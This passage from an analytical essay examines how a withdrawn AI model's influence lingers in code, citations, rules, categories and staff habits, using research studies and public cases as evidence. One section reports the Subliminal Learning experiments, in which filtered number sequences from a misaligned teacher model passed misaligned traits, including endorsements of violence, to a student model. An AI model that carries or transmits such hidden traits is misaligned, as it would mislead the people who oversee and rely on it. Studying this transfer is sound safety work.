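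Contracts are a better example of text that outlived its purpose. Government bonds sold to foreign investors have long contained a *pari passu* clause, which promises to rank the debt equally with the borrower's other debts. In 2000, a hedge fund that had rejected Peru's debt restructuring persuaded a Brussels court that the clause barred Peru from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid the fund. Peru then settled. For *The 3½ Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott (2013) examined more than a thousand sovereign debt contracts and interviewed hundreds of practitioners. They found that in the vast majority of later contracts, lawyers made virtually no attempt to clarify the wording, although a sentence or two would have done it. The lawyers who kept copying the clause could not convincingly explain its purpose. Gulati and Scott blame the way large law firms work, with lawyers quickly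 building each contract from the last one and nobody responsible for the standard text.

The clause eventually changed in 2014, when an industry association published new model wording after American courts had used the old wording against Argentina. So boilerplate can survive a costly public failure for more than a decade and still change after a bigger one. An unnecessary plumber's report only irritates people, and it may never cause a failure large enough for anyone to investigate.

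The comparison is partly weakened because doctors and lawyers copy to avoid the slow work of writing from scratch. An office with a new model can produce a letter in seconds, so its staff may use old templates less often, unless the new model itself works from them.

### How long AI-written code survives

Researchers can follow AI output most closely in software, because projects keep their code in repositories that log every change and often show which tool made it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines of code from accepted pull requests (proposed changes) in 215 open-source projects. They tracked each line until somebody changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, so lines that remained untouched were followed for at least five months.

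The researchers divided the AI tools into two groups. One was supervised assistants, mainly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, whose work developers start and review. The other was Devin, which is sold as an autonomous engineer. When every pull request counted equally, later commits (saved sets of changes) had altered 24.1% of the supervised assistants' lines, 38.0% of Devin's and 34.5% of human-written lines. Most of the AI-written code in both groups was therefore still in place.

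It is much less clear whether AI code lasts longer than human code. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked 182 projects for about a year and found that 75.8% of agents' lines survived, against 65.6% of human lines. But the agents' lines were younger on average and spread unevenly across projects. Comparing code within the same project and adjusting for file type, Xia and Miller estimated that agents' lines changed at a rate 11% higher than human lines. The uncertainty range ran from 15% lower to 45% higher, so either kind of code could be the one that changes faster.

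Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, then reanalyzed their own data in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count lines or pull requests. These choices changed the size of the difference for the supervised assistants but almost never its direction, whereas for Devin the direction depended on which choices were made.

Residual influence depends on how the surviving AI code differs from what a developer would have written. Comparing the survival of AI and human code doesn't quite measure this, because without an agent, a developer would have written something to do the same job, and much of that code would still be there too. The best evidence on the difference concerns flaws. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines needed corrective work at a 49% higher rate than human lines. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines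 and 2.7% of human lines. Agents also introduced security weaknesses at 1.14 times the human rate per line.

Many flaws in AI-written code stay in the project. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automated checks on the code before and after each of 302,600 AI-written commits and found that these introduced 484,366 distinct problems. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. The problems are probably less serious than their number suggests, since about nine in ten were "code smells", clumsy patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Some were very recent when the researchers checked, so 22.7% is not a long-run survival rate. The study also tracked no human-written commits for comparison.

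None of these studies followed a project that had stopped using its agent. Agents do some of the maintenance on their own code. In Xia and Miller's data, nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines came from other agent commits. Rahman and colleagues found that humans made most of the changes to agent code, but that when an agent did change it, it was almost always the agent that had written it. If an organization withdraws the agent, it loses that maintenance. The agent's code might then stay unchanged for longer than these figures suggest, or developers who never understood it might delete it. Researchers could find out with fairly little effort by looking for public repositories where an agent's commits suddenly stop.

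Tracing the origin of code is imperfect even with full logs. When Rahman and colleagues audited 325 pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents, they found 20 in which people had made all the substantive changes and another 71 to which both people and agents had contributed. Tracing the origin of letter templates in a shared folder would be much harder.

### Invented references that later papers repeat

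Model errors in stored text are easier to study in references, because a cited paper either exists or does not. Language models often make up references by combining real researchers' names with plausible titles. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Even before language models, some references matched no known publication because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used that earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimated that 146,932 references were invented in 2025. The baseline plays the same role as N(t), the history in which the model never arrived, in the definition of residual influence.

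Most of these errors get through the checks meant to stop them. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions.

Corrections after publication are rare. An audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University for *The Lancet*, found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. The rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). At the time of the audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers, Topaz said in an interview with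 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Many of those papers were only months old, so some of the delay is understandable. Topaz began the audit after a chatbot added an invented reference to a commentary he was writing. He missed it when he checked the references, and a journal editor found it.

A model's error spreads, rather than just persisting, when it reaches papers whose authors never used that model. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no real publication but that, according to Google Scholar, other papers also cite. Copying would explain this, but so would two authors asking the same model for sources and getting the same invented reference. Counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

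Researchers do copy references without looking at them. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found one garbled title in 16 separate papers on machine learning. The probable source was the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers, which supplied the wrong title. No language model seems to have been involved. Of the 94 researchers they surveyed, 41.5% admitted to pasting in references without checking them. Tay, a librarian, describes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He suspects ordinary human carelessness, though he notes that the citing papers are of such poor quality that their dates may be wrong as well. Google Scholar also creates entries for some works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, and a hurried reader could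 mistake such an entry for proof that the work exists.

The example closest to a rollback involves the names language models give to invented experts. A model tends to reuse the same few names, and *The Ghost Couple* (2026) shows that these names differ between versions of a model and that developers suppress them in later releases. Elena Vasquez was especially common in text from Claude Sonnet 4, according to Maiberg's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026). On Zenodo, a research archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, the researchers found 1,655 records by such nonexistent authors. All of them have genuine digital identifiers, so other databases can pick them up automatically. A later model may no longer produce these names, but the records remain in the archive. However, they came from an automated burst of uploads over 60 days, so they are evidence of what an archive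 will store, not of how an organization's staff behave.

### How stored output reaches the next model

A successor model can take in its predecessor's output by retrieval or by training. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt. The model does not change, and the influence ends when the passage leaves the collection. Tay saw this happen when he asked the free version of ChatGPT, which can search the web, to find the nonexistent paper. ChatGPT replied that the paper was real and pointed to a journal's web page, but the page was for another article that cited it. The paid version only sometimes spotted the fake.

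In some ways, a company's own files are less safe than the open web, which Tay's test used. A careful system can check a reference against databases of real publications, but no such database exists for the statement that small leaks need a plumber's report. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about policy memos and clinical notes, where they expect errors to be more common and harder to detect than in science.

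Training on old output changes the model itself. An AI company may collect the output from the web, or the claims office may fine-tune a new model, training it further on the office's own letters. A model fine-tuned on letters that ask for plumber's reports will learn to ask for them, and deleting the letters afterward will not make it stop. Nobody has yet measured this feedback for invented references and names. Zhao and colleagues warn of it, and the lead researcher on *The Ghost Couple* told Maiberg that the names are already feeding back into models. Tay doubts that any single false reference appears in training data often enough to make much difference. He is probably right about single references, but the same request may appear in thousands of an office's letters.

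Experiments suggest that screening the letters first and removing every one that asks for needless documents may not be enough. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and then had it write nothing but sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a "student" model on them. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward.

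Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers made another teacher broadly misaligned by training it on insecure code, had it write numbers, and removed any with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, and some of those answers endorsed violence. The rate was below 1% for students trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

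This worked only when teacher and student shared a base model or had closely related ones. Numbers from a teacher built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano had no effect on a student built on Qwen2.5. The researchers also proved a theorem that helps explain why. If two models start from the same parameters, one small training step toward the teacher's output, on any subject, moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's, or at least not away from them. A student with different starting parameters has no such link to the teacher. Showing a model the number sequences in its prompt had no comparable effect, so the hidden transfer seems to require training and is not a concern for retrieval.

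If the claims office fine-tunes a different company's model on the old letters, that model should therefore pick up only what is visible in them. A close relative of the old model might pick up more, and the office may not know that the two are related, because vendors seldom disclose it. A rollback alone avoids this problem because the earlier version finished its training before the withdrawn model wrote anything. It can pick up hidden traits only if the office then trains it on the withdrawn model's output. The experiments also used thousands of examples from a single teacher model, unedited by people, whereas many people work on the office's letters. The visible request for a plumber's report, which any model can learn from any other, is probably the bigger risk.

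### Zomato's ban on AI dish images

Zomato, one of India's two largest food delivery platforms, is among the few organizations that have gone back and removed a model's output. In late 2023, Zomato and its rival Swiggy gave restaurants AI tools for making pictures of their dishes. Customers complained that the pictures were misleading, and Zomato banned AI images of dishes on August 18, 2024. Swiggy continued to allow them. Dai, Li and Telang (2026), in *Generative AI Content Governance and Market Outcomes*, report that Zomato used detection software to find and remove AI images, including those posted before the ban, and threatened to delist restaurants that broke the rule.

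Dai and colleagues compared the two platforms using the orders of 9,723 consumers from March 2024 to February 2025. After the ban, orders at Zomato's restaurants rose 10.4% and revenue rose 9.3% relative to Swiggy's. Most of the extra orders came from people trying a restaurant for the first time, which fits the idea that customers trusted the pictures more. The ban also drew wide press coverage, and some of the gain may have come from customers growing suspicious of Swiggy.

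It is harder to tell how thoroughly Zomato removed the old images. In a later sample of some 86,000 dish images from Kolkata, Swiggy's showed much stronger signs of AI generation than Zomato's. But Dai and colleagues could not observe the images from before the ban, so they can't say how many Zomato removed, or whether it had fewer to begin with. The rise in orders doesn't show how many were removed either, because it measures how customers reacted.

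Zomato also had an easier job than the claims office would, because a template that three people have edited has none of the advantages of a dish image. The image is a separate file in a known place, software can check it for traces of AI, and a restaurant can replace it with a photograph.

The ban did not remove the AI images that restaurants used on other platforms. About 20% of the restaurants that sell on both Zomato and Swiggy show different images on each, and some of them use pictures on Swiggy that look more AI-generated than the ones on Zomato. One café in Chennai had no AI images on its Zomato page, but its Swiggy page still advertised a bright green watermelon juice.

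## Decision rules, categories and thresholds set while the model was in use

A rule can outlast both the model that led to it and everything the model wrote. In the invented claims office, the rule is that larger leaks need a plumber's report. Handlers apply it to every new leak without opening an old file or prompting a model, so the rule would remain even if the office rewrote its prompts and archived its templates.

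### How a score becomes a rule

Suppose the office's model also gave each claim a score from 0 to 100 for how well the claimant had documented it. At first the score was only advice, which handlers glanced at before making their own decisions.

Then the manager noticed that handlers usually wrote back to claimants who scored below 70, so she ordered that nobody pay such a claim without a supervisor's signature. Claims scoring 69 and 12 now got the same treatment, although the model rated them very differently. She based the cut-off on what handlers were already doing in response to the model's scores. Nobody had checked whether claims below 70 were more often false.

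Claims that came in by phone had no score, so the manager looked for a sign that handlers could check without one. She found that leak claims above $150 mostly scored below 70 and added a line to the checklist: "Leak over $150: get a plumber's report."

The checklist then changed people's jobs. There were more reports to chase, so the office hired two clerks to chase them. It also set handlers a target of having 90% of their files complete at the first review. The clerks' jobs now depended on the rule, and a handler who skipped the report would miss her target. By then nobody needed the score. When the managers withdrew the model, the score disappeared from the screen, but the checklist, the clerks and the target stayed.

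The rule can even exaggerate the model's tendency. Suppose 40 of every 100 leak claims are for more than $150, and the model scored 30 of those and 5 of the smaller claims below 70. The score alone would hold up 35 leak claims in 100. The checklist alone holds up 40, including 10 that the model would have let through, so the office is now stricter on leaks than the model was. Its overall rate of requests can still fall, as it did from 45 to 32, because leaks are only part of its work.

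An office may also keep its old cut-off when it switches to a new model. If the new model gives lower scores and puts half of all claims below the cut-off of 70, the office will send those claims to a supervisor, even though neither model recommended sending that many.

Managers also have reason to turn a model's advice into a rule because colleagues give weight to advice from a machine. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-year trial of PRECOBS, a burglary-prediction program, in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Its operators said colleagues were more likely to accept a suggestion to patrol a neighborhood if the software backed it. Operators no longer have that backing once the software is gone, and a written rule is an obvious substitute.

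### The Los Angeles list of twelve

The Los Angeles police went through similar steps in Operation LASER, a program against violent and gun crime that began in one part of the city in 2011. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). One half of LASER singled out people the department called Chronic Offenders. Analysts looked up each person's history with Palantir software and added up points by a fixed formula. The formula was much simpler than a language model, which makes it easier to follow how scores led to rules.

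A two-page document from October 2017, headed "Purpose and Check List", set out the criteria for the 2017 version. A person got 5 points for belonging to a gang and 5 for being on parole or probation. Each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years added 5 points, as did each incident involving a gun. Each "quality police contact" added 1. Analysts ranked people by their totals, and the top 12 in each police area went on its list. Analysts could then produce a bulletin on each person for officers to see at roll call. The area's commander assigned a unit to follow up, and the unit had to report every two weeks on what it had done.

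The number 12 worked as a quota, so an area with three very dangerous residents still had to find nine more names. The database held 637 people when the department suspended it in August 2018. Their point totals ranged from 0 to 101, and about 59% had 25 points or fewer. Only 255 people had itemized points, and 44% of those had at most one counted arrest for a violent crime.

### Whether written rules govern what people do

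Scholars of routines disagree about how much a checklist like this matters. In *The performativity of routines* (2008), Luciana D'Adderio argues that written procedures and the software that contains them shape work as well as describe it, by setting out which steps come next and what counts as finished. People adapt the procedures and work around them, and the procedures change in turn, but D'Adderio holds that a theory of routines has to give procedures and software a central place.

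Pentland and Feldman put the opposite emphasis in *Designing routines* (2008), whose subtitle refers to "the folly of designing artifacts, while hoping for patterns of action". Artifacts include forms, checklists and software. A manager can write a checklist, but the people doing the work produce the pattern of action. They may ignore the checklist, interpret it in their own way or use it for something else, which is how the claims handlers' conduct could differ from their office's checklist after the model is withdrawn.

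LASER offers evidence for both views. The inspectors visited eight areas that had used the program for more than two years. Five picked people based on verbal or other informal tips from officers, and two did not use the points at all. Across the city, 112 of the 637 people in the database had zero points. Two areas did no follow-up, while another told patrol officers to try to contact people on the list every day. The checklist clearly did not produce a single pattern of action, much as Pentland and Feldman would expect. Its vagueness probably contributed, since the department's documents never defined a "quality" contact or specified which crimes counted as violent.

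However, in three of the areas that chose people based on tips, officers calculated the points afterward because the database required a score. D'Adderio's account fits this practice better. A later reader of those entries could easily conclude, wrongly, that officers had chosen the person based on points. The label also spread beyond the program, to three areas that were not yet due to join LASER but had produced their own Chronic Offender bulletins.

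Whether a rule outlasts the model may depend largely on whether software enforces it. If handlers at the claims office can't close a leak claim in the system without a plumber's report, they will get the report or upload something that passes for one. They can ignore a line on a paper checklist far more easily. An investigator would therefore learn more from the required fields in the software than from the office manual.

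### Los Angeles after LASER and PredPol

The department suspended the Chronic Offender half of LASER in August 2018 and ended the whole program in April 2019, after members of its civilian oversight panel questioned whether data-driven policing worked. A year later it dropped PredPol, a commercial program that predicted which 500-by-500-foot squares of the city would have the most crime over the next 12 hours. The police chief, Michel Moore, blamed the financial strain of the pandemic. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition thought its years of campaigning against both programs had more to do with the decision.

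The department planned to continue some of the practice after PredPol ended. TNW (2020) reported that Moore said the department's crime analysts had similar tools and methods that could do the work for now. According to Courthouse News, the department planned to stop collecting information on the people it considered most likely to commit crimes, but to rework rather than end its strategies for concentrating officers in high-crime areas.

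The successor program started in April 2020, and the department described it in a guidebook, *Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021). It replaced LASER Zones with Neighborhood Engagement Areas. The guidebook defines these as places where, among other things, crime has increased over the past year, as quoted in *Neighborhood Engagement Areas* on Architecture of Surveillance, a website critical of the police. According to the website, the new program keeps many of LASER's elements, "but renamed and reorganized".

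The critics have a good case that the department still singles out parts of the city for extra police attention, but a weaker case that LASER is the reason. Hotspot policing already existed, and the federal initiative that paid for LASER asked police forces to build on it. Los Angeles would probably be marking high-crime areas today even if it had never run LASER, so this part of the practice does not count as residual influence. The criteria have also changed. Analysts drew LASER Zones around dense clusters of violent and gun-related crime, whereas an Engagement Area depends partly on whether crime has risen.

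Researchers could test for LASER's influence by giving the same crime records and the new criteria to analysts from another city. If the department's Engagement Areas overlapped with the old LASER Zones much more than the areas those analysts chose, the old map would probably have influenced the new one. The test would not detect any influence that came through the crime records, because officers who spend more time in a zone may record more crime there. That influence may be small. In 2018, police cars in service spent an average of 4.6 hours a day in each zone, and only about half an hour of that went to activity officers had started themselves, such as stopping a driver.

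Harm to individuals is a separate question from whether police habits persisted. Residents told the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition about heavy policing and profiling in their neighborhoods. Someone arrested because of a LASER bulletin would still have that arrest on record today, even if no officer remembered the "Chronic Offender" label. The inspectors found that most people on the lists had few or no actual contacts with the police, and the inspectors often could not tell whether LASER had led to a particular arrest or stop.

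### The Dutch benefits scandal and the fraud register

The harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was far greater. Frimpong reports that families often had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and that youth-protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases as a secondary result of the financial damage. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, report that the government paid €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused, though the payments came slowly. These families still suffer these harms whether or not officials still use the algorithm's risk scores.

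To find out whether officials also kept using the algorithm's categories, an investigator would have to test whether, after 2019, they still chose to check families with dual nationality more often than similar families without it. Even if they did, this would not show whether officials had learned this suspicion from the algorithm or already held it.

The tax authority's fraud register may be a better place to look for surviving categories. The authority recorded signs of possible fraud in this separate database, known by its Dutch initials, FSV. It took the register offline in February 2020, and the Dutch data protection authority fined it €3.7 million in 2022 for keeping the register unlawfully. Like the claims office's INCOMPLETE mark, a label such as "possible fraud" can be copied into other files, and taking the register offline does not remove those copies.

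The Dutch state used a third system, SyRI, which combined data from different agencies to look for welfare fraud. A court stopped it in 2020 because it violated human rights. SyRI is the Dutch case in *Automating Public Services*, so the report's findings on the Netherlands are not evidence about the childcare scandal.

### What studies of canceled systems record

Redden and colleagues found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or canceled by about 2020. Of these, 31 had already been in use. They mainly asked why the systems ended. Doubts about effectiveness played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26 and legal action in 19. They say much less about how officials made the same decisions afterward, though two of their twelve detailed case studies bear on this.

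Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to sort people in custody into high, medium and low risk of reoffending. Only those it rated medium risk could qualify for Checkpoint, an alternative to prosecution. HART was designed to overestimate high risk, to avoid rating dangerous people as safe, and this would have excluded some people who were actually medium risk. The force confirmed that it had dropped HART in September 2020. It then needed either a new way to identify medium-risk people or a new entry requirement. If it asked officers to identify medium-risk people themselves, they would still have been using HART's three categories, and might also have kept overestimating high risk as it did.

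Michigan replaced the rule as well as the software after its unemployment agency used an automated system, MiDAS, to accuse people of fraud and made the accused prove their innocence. The agency stopped using MiDAS for this purpose in 2015, and in 2017 the state legislature passed a law requiring humans to make fraud assessments. The law could not by itself stop a human investigator from treating as suspicious the same mismatches in the records that MiDAS had looked for.

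Johnson and colleagues examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with at least one organization abandoning the system. When an organization abandoned an algorithm that was already in use, it usually let past decisions stand. As far as they could tell, nobody reopened the child welfare investigations that Oregon had closed while using a screening algorithm. But British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead, and a legal settlement in Idaho restored the original budgets of disabled people whose home care an algorithm had cut.

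A past decision that nobody corrects is primarily a lasting harm to the person concerned, but it also carries the model's influence forward if the next decision starts from it. Suppose a care agency sets each person's hours by adjusting last year's figure. If the algorithm cut someone's hours from 40 to 25, every later award would be lower, even if the human assessor setting it had never seen the algorithm. Restoring the original figure, as in Idaho, both repairs the harm and keeps the cut from affecting later awards.

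Organizations may also fall back on old categories because they have nothing ready to replace them. Johnson and colleagues found that when US courts ruled algorithms for assessing benefit claims illegal, officials scrambled to build a new process and train human assessors. They describe a "domino effect" in which the more that other work depends on an algorithm, the more has to change when it is removed. An agency that needs assessors within weeks might plausibly give them the old forms, with the algorithm's questions in the same order, but the study did not measure this.

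It is unknown how Amazon's recruiters worked after the company dropped its hiring tool, because Amazon has never published a review of the tool and no independent auditor examined it. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that Amazon re-examined the résumés the tool had marked down.

Both studies relied heavily on public sources, so they mostly cover systems that attracted reporters, campaigners or lawyers. An office that quietly retires an unremarkable model is unlikely to appear in either. The rules it set while using the model may survive more easily, because no court has examined them and no news coverage has led staff to distrust them.

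### How long laboratories kept an old kidney formula

Medicine has figures on how quickly organizations give up an old formula. Doctors judge kidney function by an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. Laboratories calculate this estimate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Under a 2009 formula, they multiplied it by 1.159 for Black patients. A result below 60 that lasts for three months or more is a sign of chronic kidney disease. A blood test that gave a result of 55 for a patient who is not Black would therefore give about 64 for an otherwise identical Black patient, which is above the threshold. In September 2021, researchers published a new formula without race, and a task force of the two main American kidney organizations recommended that laboratories switch immediately.

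The College of American Pathologists surveyed laboratories in March 2022, six months later. ARUP, a laboratory company whose chief medical officer helped run the survey, reports that 76.9% of respondents knew about the new formula and just over 30% had adopted it. Bonislawski (2022), a journalist who covers diagnostics, reports that more than half of the others did not know when they would switch. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, a review that supports the change, gives an adoption rate of 65.8% in the college's 2023 survey. About a third of laboratories had still not moved to the new creatinine formula well over a year after the recommendation, though some of them may have been using another formula or leaving out the adjustment for race.

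Patients saw the change sooner than these numbers suggest. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, an opinion article against the new formula, notes that Quest and LabCorp, which together handle over 40% of American tests, both switched during 2022. According to the article, 70% of recent laboratory reports in a database of 167 million patients used the new formula by late October that year. A few large organizations had switched most of the tests while many small ones had yet to act. Similarly, if the five biggest of an insurer's forty branches handled most of its claims and dropped the plumber's report, most claimants would notice, even though the rule was still in force in the other thirty-five.

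The kidney formula is an imperfect analogy for rules left over from a model. Some laboratories may have delayed because they agreed with the article's objections, and others because they had to reprogram their systems. But conditions mostly favored a quick change, because the old formula had a name, a national body had told everyone to drop it, and a replacement was ready. None of this is true of the claims office's $150 rule, and its handlers may not know that it came from a model. Laboratories have also kept unsuitable formulas when race was not at issue. In a 2019 survey by the same college, 23% of some 6,200 laboratories were using an equation unsuited to the standardized way of measuring creatinine, a technical fault that attracted far less attention.

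Laboratories changed how they calculated the estimate, but doctors kept comparing it with the same threshold of 60, as the claims office would if it kept its cut-off of 70 for a new model. The surveys counted laboratories rather than doctors, so they can't show whether doctors who had spent years adjusting for race still did so in their heads.

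## Whether staff go on making the model's errors

Even if the claims office deleted the $150 rule, its handlers might go on asking for plumber's reports out of habit. Searching the files wouldn't reveal such a habit, but psychologists can test for one by giving people an AI with a known fault, taking the AI away, and counting how often they make the same errors on their own.

### An invented disease and a faulty assistant

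In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked volunteers to diagnose a made-up disease, Lindsay Syndrome, from pictures of tissue. Each picture was a grid of 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and negative if it had more light cells. Half the participants learned the opposite rule. Everyone practiced first, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than five of six samples right.

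Some participants then classified 60 samples, each with a POSITIVE or NEGATIVE label above the picture. They believed the labels came from an AI, but the researchers had set them in advance. The labels were right for 50 samples and wrong for the ten critical cases, the samples that were 40% dark, which should have been labelled NEGATIVE. None of these ten appeared among the first ten samples, so participants had time to start trusting the labels.

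The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people follow wrong labels while they can see them. Students with the labels misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical cases, compared with 0.7 for students without them. The experiment didn't include a later phase in which the labels were removed, so it didn't directly test whether the errors continue after withdrawal.

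In the second experiment, half of the 199 people recruited online began with an AI's labels and half worked alone throughout. With the labels, the first group got 35% of the critical cases wrong, compared with 6% for the people working alone. Both groups then classified 25 more samples without labels, and their error rates were 18% and 5%. Removing the AI closed a little more than half of the gap. Five of the new samples were exactly half dark and half light, so the rule gave no answer for them. People who had used the AI put 58% of these in the category its errors had favored, compared with 43% for those who had worked alone.

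In the third experiment, 197 people each classified 40 samples with the labels and 40 without. One group started with the labels and the other started without them. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the critical cases wrong while it was on and 33% after it was off, a drop too small to be statistically significant. The fairest comparison is the other group's unaided phase, when the error rate was 7%. Tiredness could explain a little of the difference, because that group did its unaided phase first. But tired people should make mistakes on every kind of sample, and these participants made very few except on the critical cases.

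The people who started alone were no harder to mislead, although Vicente and Matute had expected them to be, since they had just done the task well for 40 samples. Their error rate on critical cases rose from 7% to 37% once the labels appeared. About 81% of the participants in this experiment reported noticing mistakes in the AI's advice, so knowing that it was fallible did not help much either.

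The averages hide large differences between people. In the third experiment, individual error rates on unaided critical cases had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. It would have been about 15 if everyone had had the same 33% chance of error, and about 47 if a third of participants had made the error every time and the rest never. Many participants must therefore have gone almost back to normal, while others kept making the AI's mistake on most of the critical cases. If the same is true of claims handlers, a minority of them could be making most of the needless requests after a rollback.

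### The same task with medical students

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the task with 86 medical students and gave half of them the faulty AI. In the phase without AI help, the error rate on critical cases was .26 among students who had used the AI and .01 among those who had not. On the evenly split samples, students who had used the AI made the biased choice with probability .76, compared with .39 for the others.

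The researchers had thought that medical students might take a diagnosis more seriously than members of the public and rely less on the AI, but they found no sign of this. The students were in their first or third year and about 20 years old on average, and the task needed no medical knowledge, so the study can't show how a practicing physician would behave.

The published significance tests also wrongly treat every answer as independent, although the 215 unaided answers on critical cases in each group came from only 43 people. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point this out and use the figures only descriptively. A gap of 25 percentage points would probably remain significant in a better test, and the 2023 experiments, which analyzed their results person by person, found the same pattern.

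Students who had used the AI also kept some benefit from it. In the unaided phase, they made almost no errors on the samples it had labeled correctly, while the other students got about 2% of those samples wrong.

### How one shifted threshold could produce the whole pattern

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest that a single cause could explain the students' bad habit on the critical cases, their bias on the ambiguous ones and their slightly better judgment on the rest, more simply than several separate habits would. The AI's fault can be described as a decision threshold in the wrong place, and a person who took over that threshold would show all three effects.

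Let d be the percentage of dark cells in a sample. The two rules are then:

Correct rule: positive if d > 50

The AI's rule: positive if d > 35

The AI's answers would be the same with any threshold from 30% up to just below 40%. The AI's rule and the correct rule agree on samples that are 20%, 30%, 60%, 70% or 80% dark. At 40%, the AI's rule gives the wrong answer. At 50%, it gives "positive", while the correct rule gives no answer.

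The lower threshold can also explain the small improvement on other samples. People judge proportions imprecisely, so they make most of their mistakes close to the threshold. Lowering it from 50% to 35% moves it further from the samples that are 60% dark, which become easier, and closer to those that are 30% dark, which become harder.

Later results allow a rough check. The third experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reversed the fault, so that the AI was always wrong about samples that were 60% dark. This is equivalent to a threshold of about 65, so errors should rise for samples that are 60% or 70% dark and fall for lighter ones. The table gives error rates in the unaided phase for people who had used the AI without any warning about its reliability, and for people who had never used it.

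| Dark cells in the sample | Change expected from a threshold of 65 | Had used the AI | Never used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Slightly fewer errors | 2% | 4% |
| 40% | Fewer errors | 6% | 13% |
| 60% | Many more errors | 24% | 6% |
| 70% | Slightly more errors | 4% | 0% |

All four differences are in the expected direction, but only the one for the 60% samples is large. The others could easily be due to chance. The 13% is also odd, because people working alone had made fewer errors on those samples in earlier studies. Vicente and Matute suspect that dark cells stand out more and make a sample look darker than it is.

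In their 2023 paper, Vicente and Matute also considered whether people made unaided errors because they needed time to start looking carefully again after relying on labels. That would be closer to dependence than to adopting the AI's tendency. It may explain part of the result of the second experiment, in which errors fell by about half when the labels disappeared. But it does not explain why errors in the third experiment did not fall during 40 unaided samples. Careless looking should also produce mistakes in both directions, but participants almost never misjudged the samples that were 60% dark, which are as close to an even split as the critical cases.

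If a handler in the claims office had picked up a threshold from the model, it would be easy to miss. Suppose experienced handlers used to want a plumber's report for leaks above $500, and the old model behaved as if the limit were $150. A handler who had absorbed the model's limit would treat a $100 leak and a $2,000 leak as before. She would ask for unnecessary reports only on claims between $150 and $500. An auditor who tested her with obvious cases would find nothing wrong, and she might sincerely say that her standards had not changed.

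### Extra errors in a month

Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a month, and 100 of them are of the kind that its old model always got wrong. If its staff behave like the medical students, then after the model has gone they will make

100 × (.26 − .01) = 25

extra errors a month on these cases, with no model running.

The 2-percentage-point improvement on the other 900 cases would prevent about 18 errors, although the published rates are rounded and the true number could be half that. If it prevented 18, the office's total would rise by only 7 errors in 1,000 cases. A manager who watched the overall error rate might reasonably conclude that the old model had no lasting effect, even though 25 more customers of one kind received a wrong decision every month.

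The calculation also leaves out cases with no clear right answer, where no decision would count as an error. If the office had another 50 of those, the students' figures imply that staff would decide about 18 more of them in the direction the model favored.

The word "month" is the weakest part of this example, because the students' unaided phase came straight after the AI phase and consisted of only 25 samples. Nobody tested them again a week later to see whether the 26% had fallen.

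### Warnings and feedback while the model is in use

The 2026 experiments mainly tested whether a warning could protect people. In the first, Vicente and Matute told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told a third group nothing about its accuracy. The two statements are equivalent, but the first draws attention to the errors. In the unaided phase, the three groups got 7%, 13% and 19% of the critical cases wrong, respectively. This order is consistent with a protective effect, but the differences were not statistically significant.

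In the second experiment, some participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. When working without the AI, they made about half as many errors on critical cases as participants who had not read the warning. The third experiment repeated this with 243 participants and included a group that never used the AI. The unaided error rates were 15% with the warning, 24% without it and 6% in the group that never used the AI.

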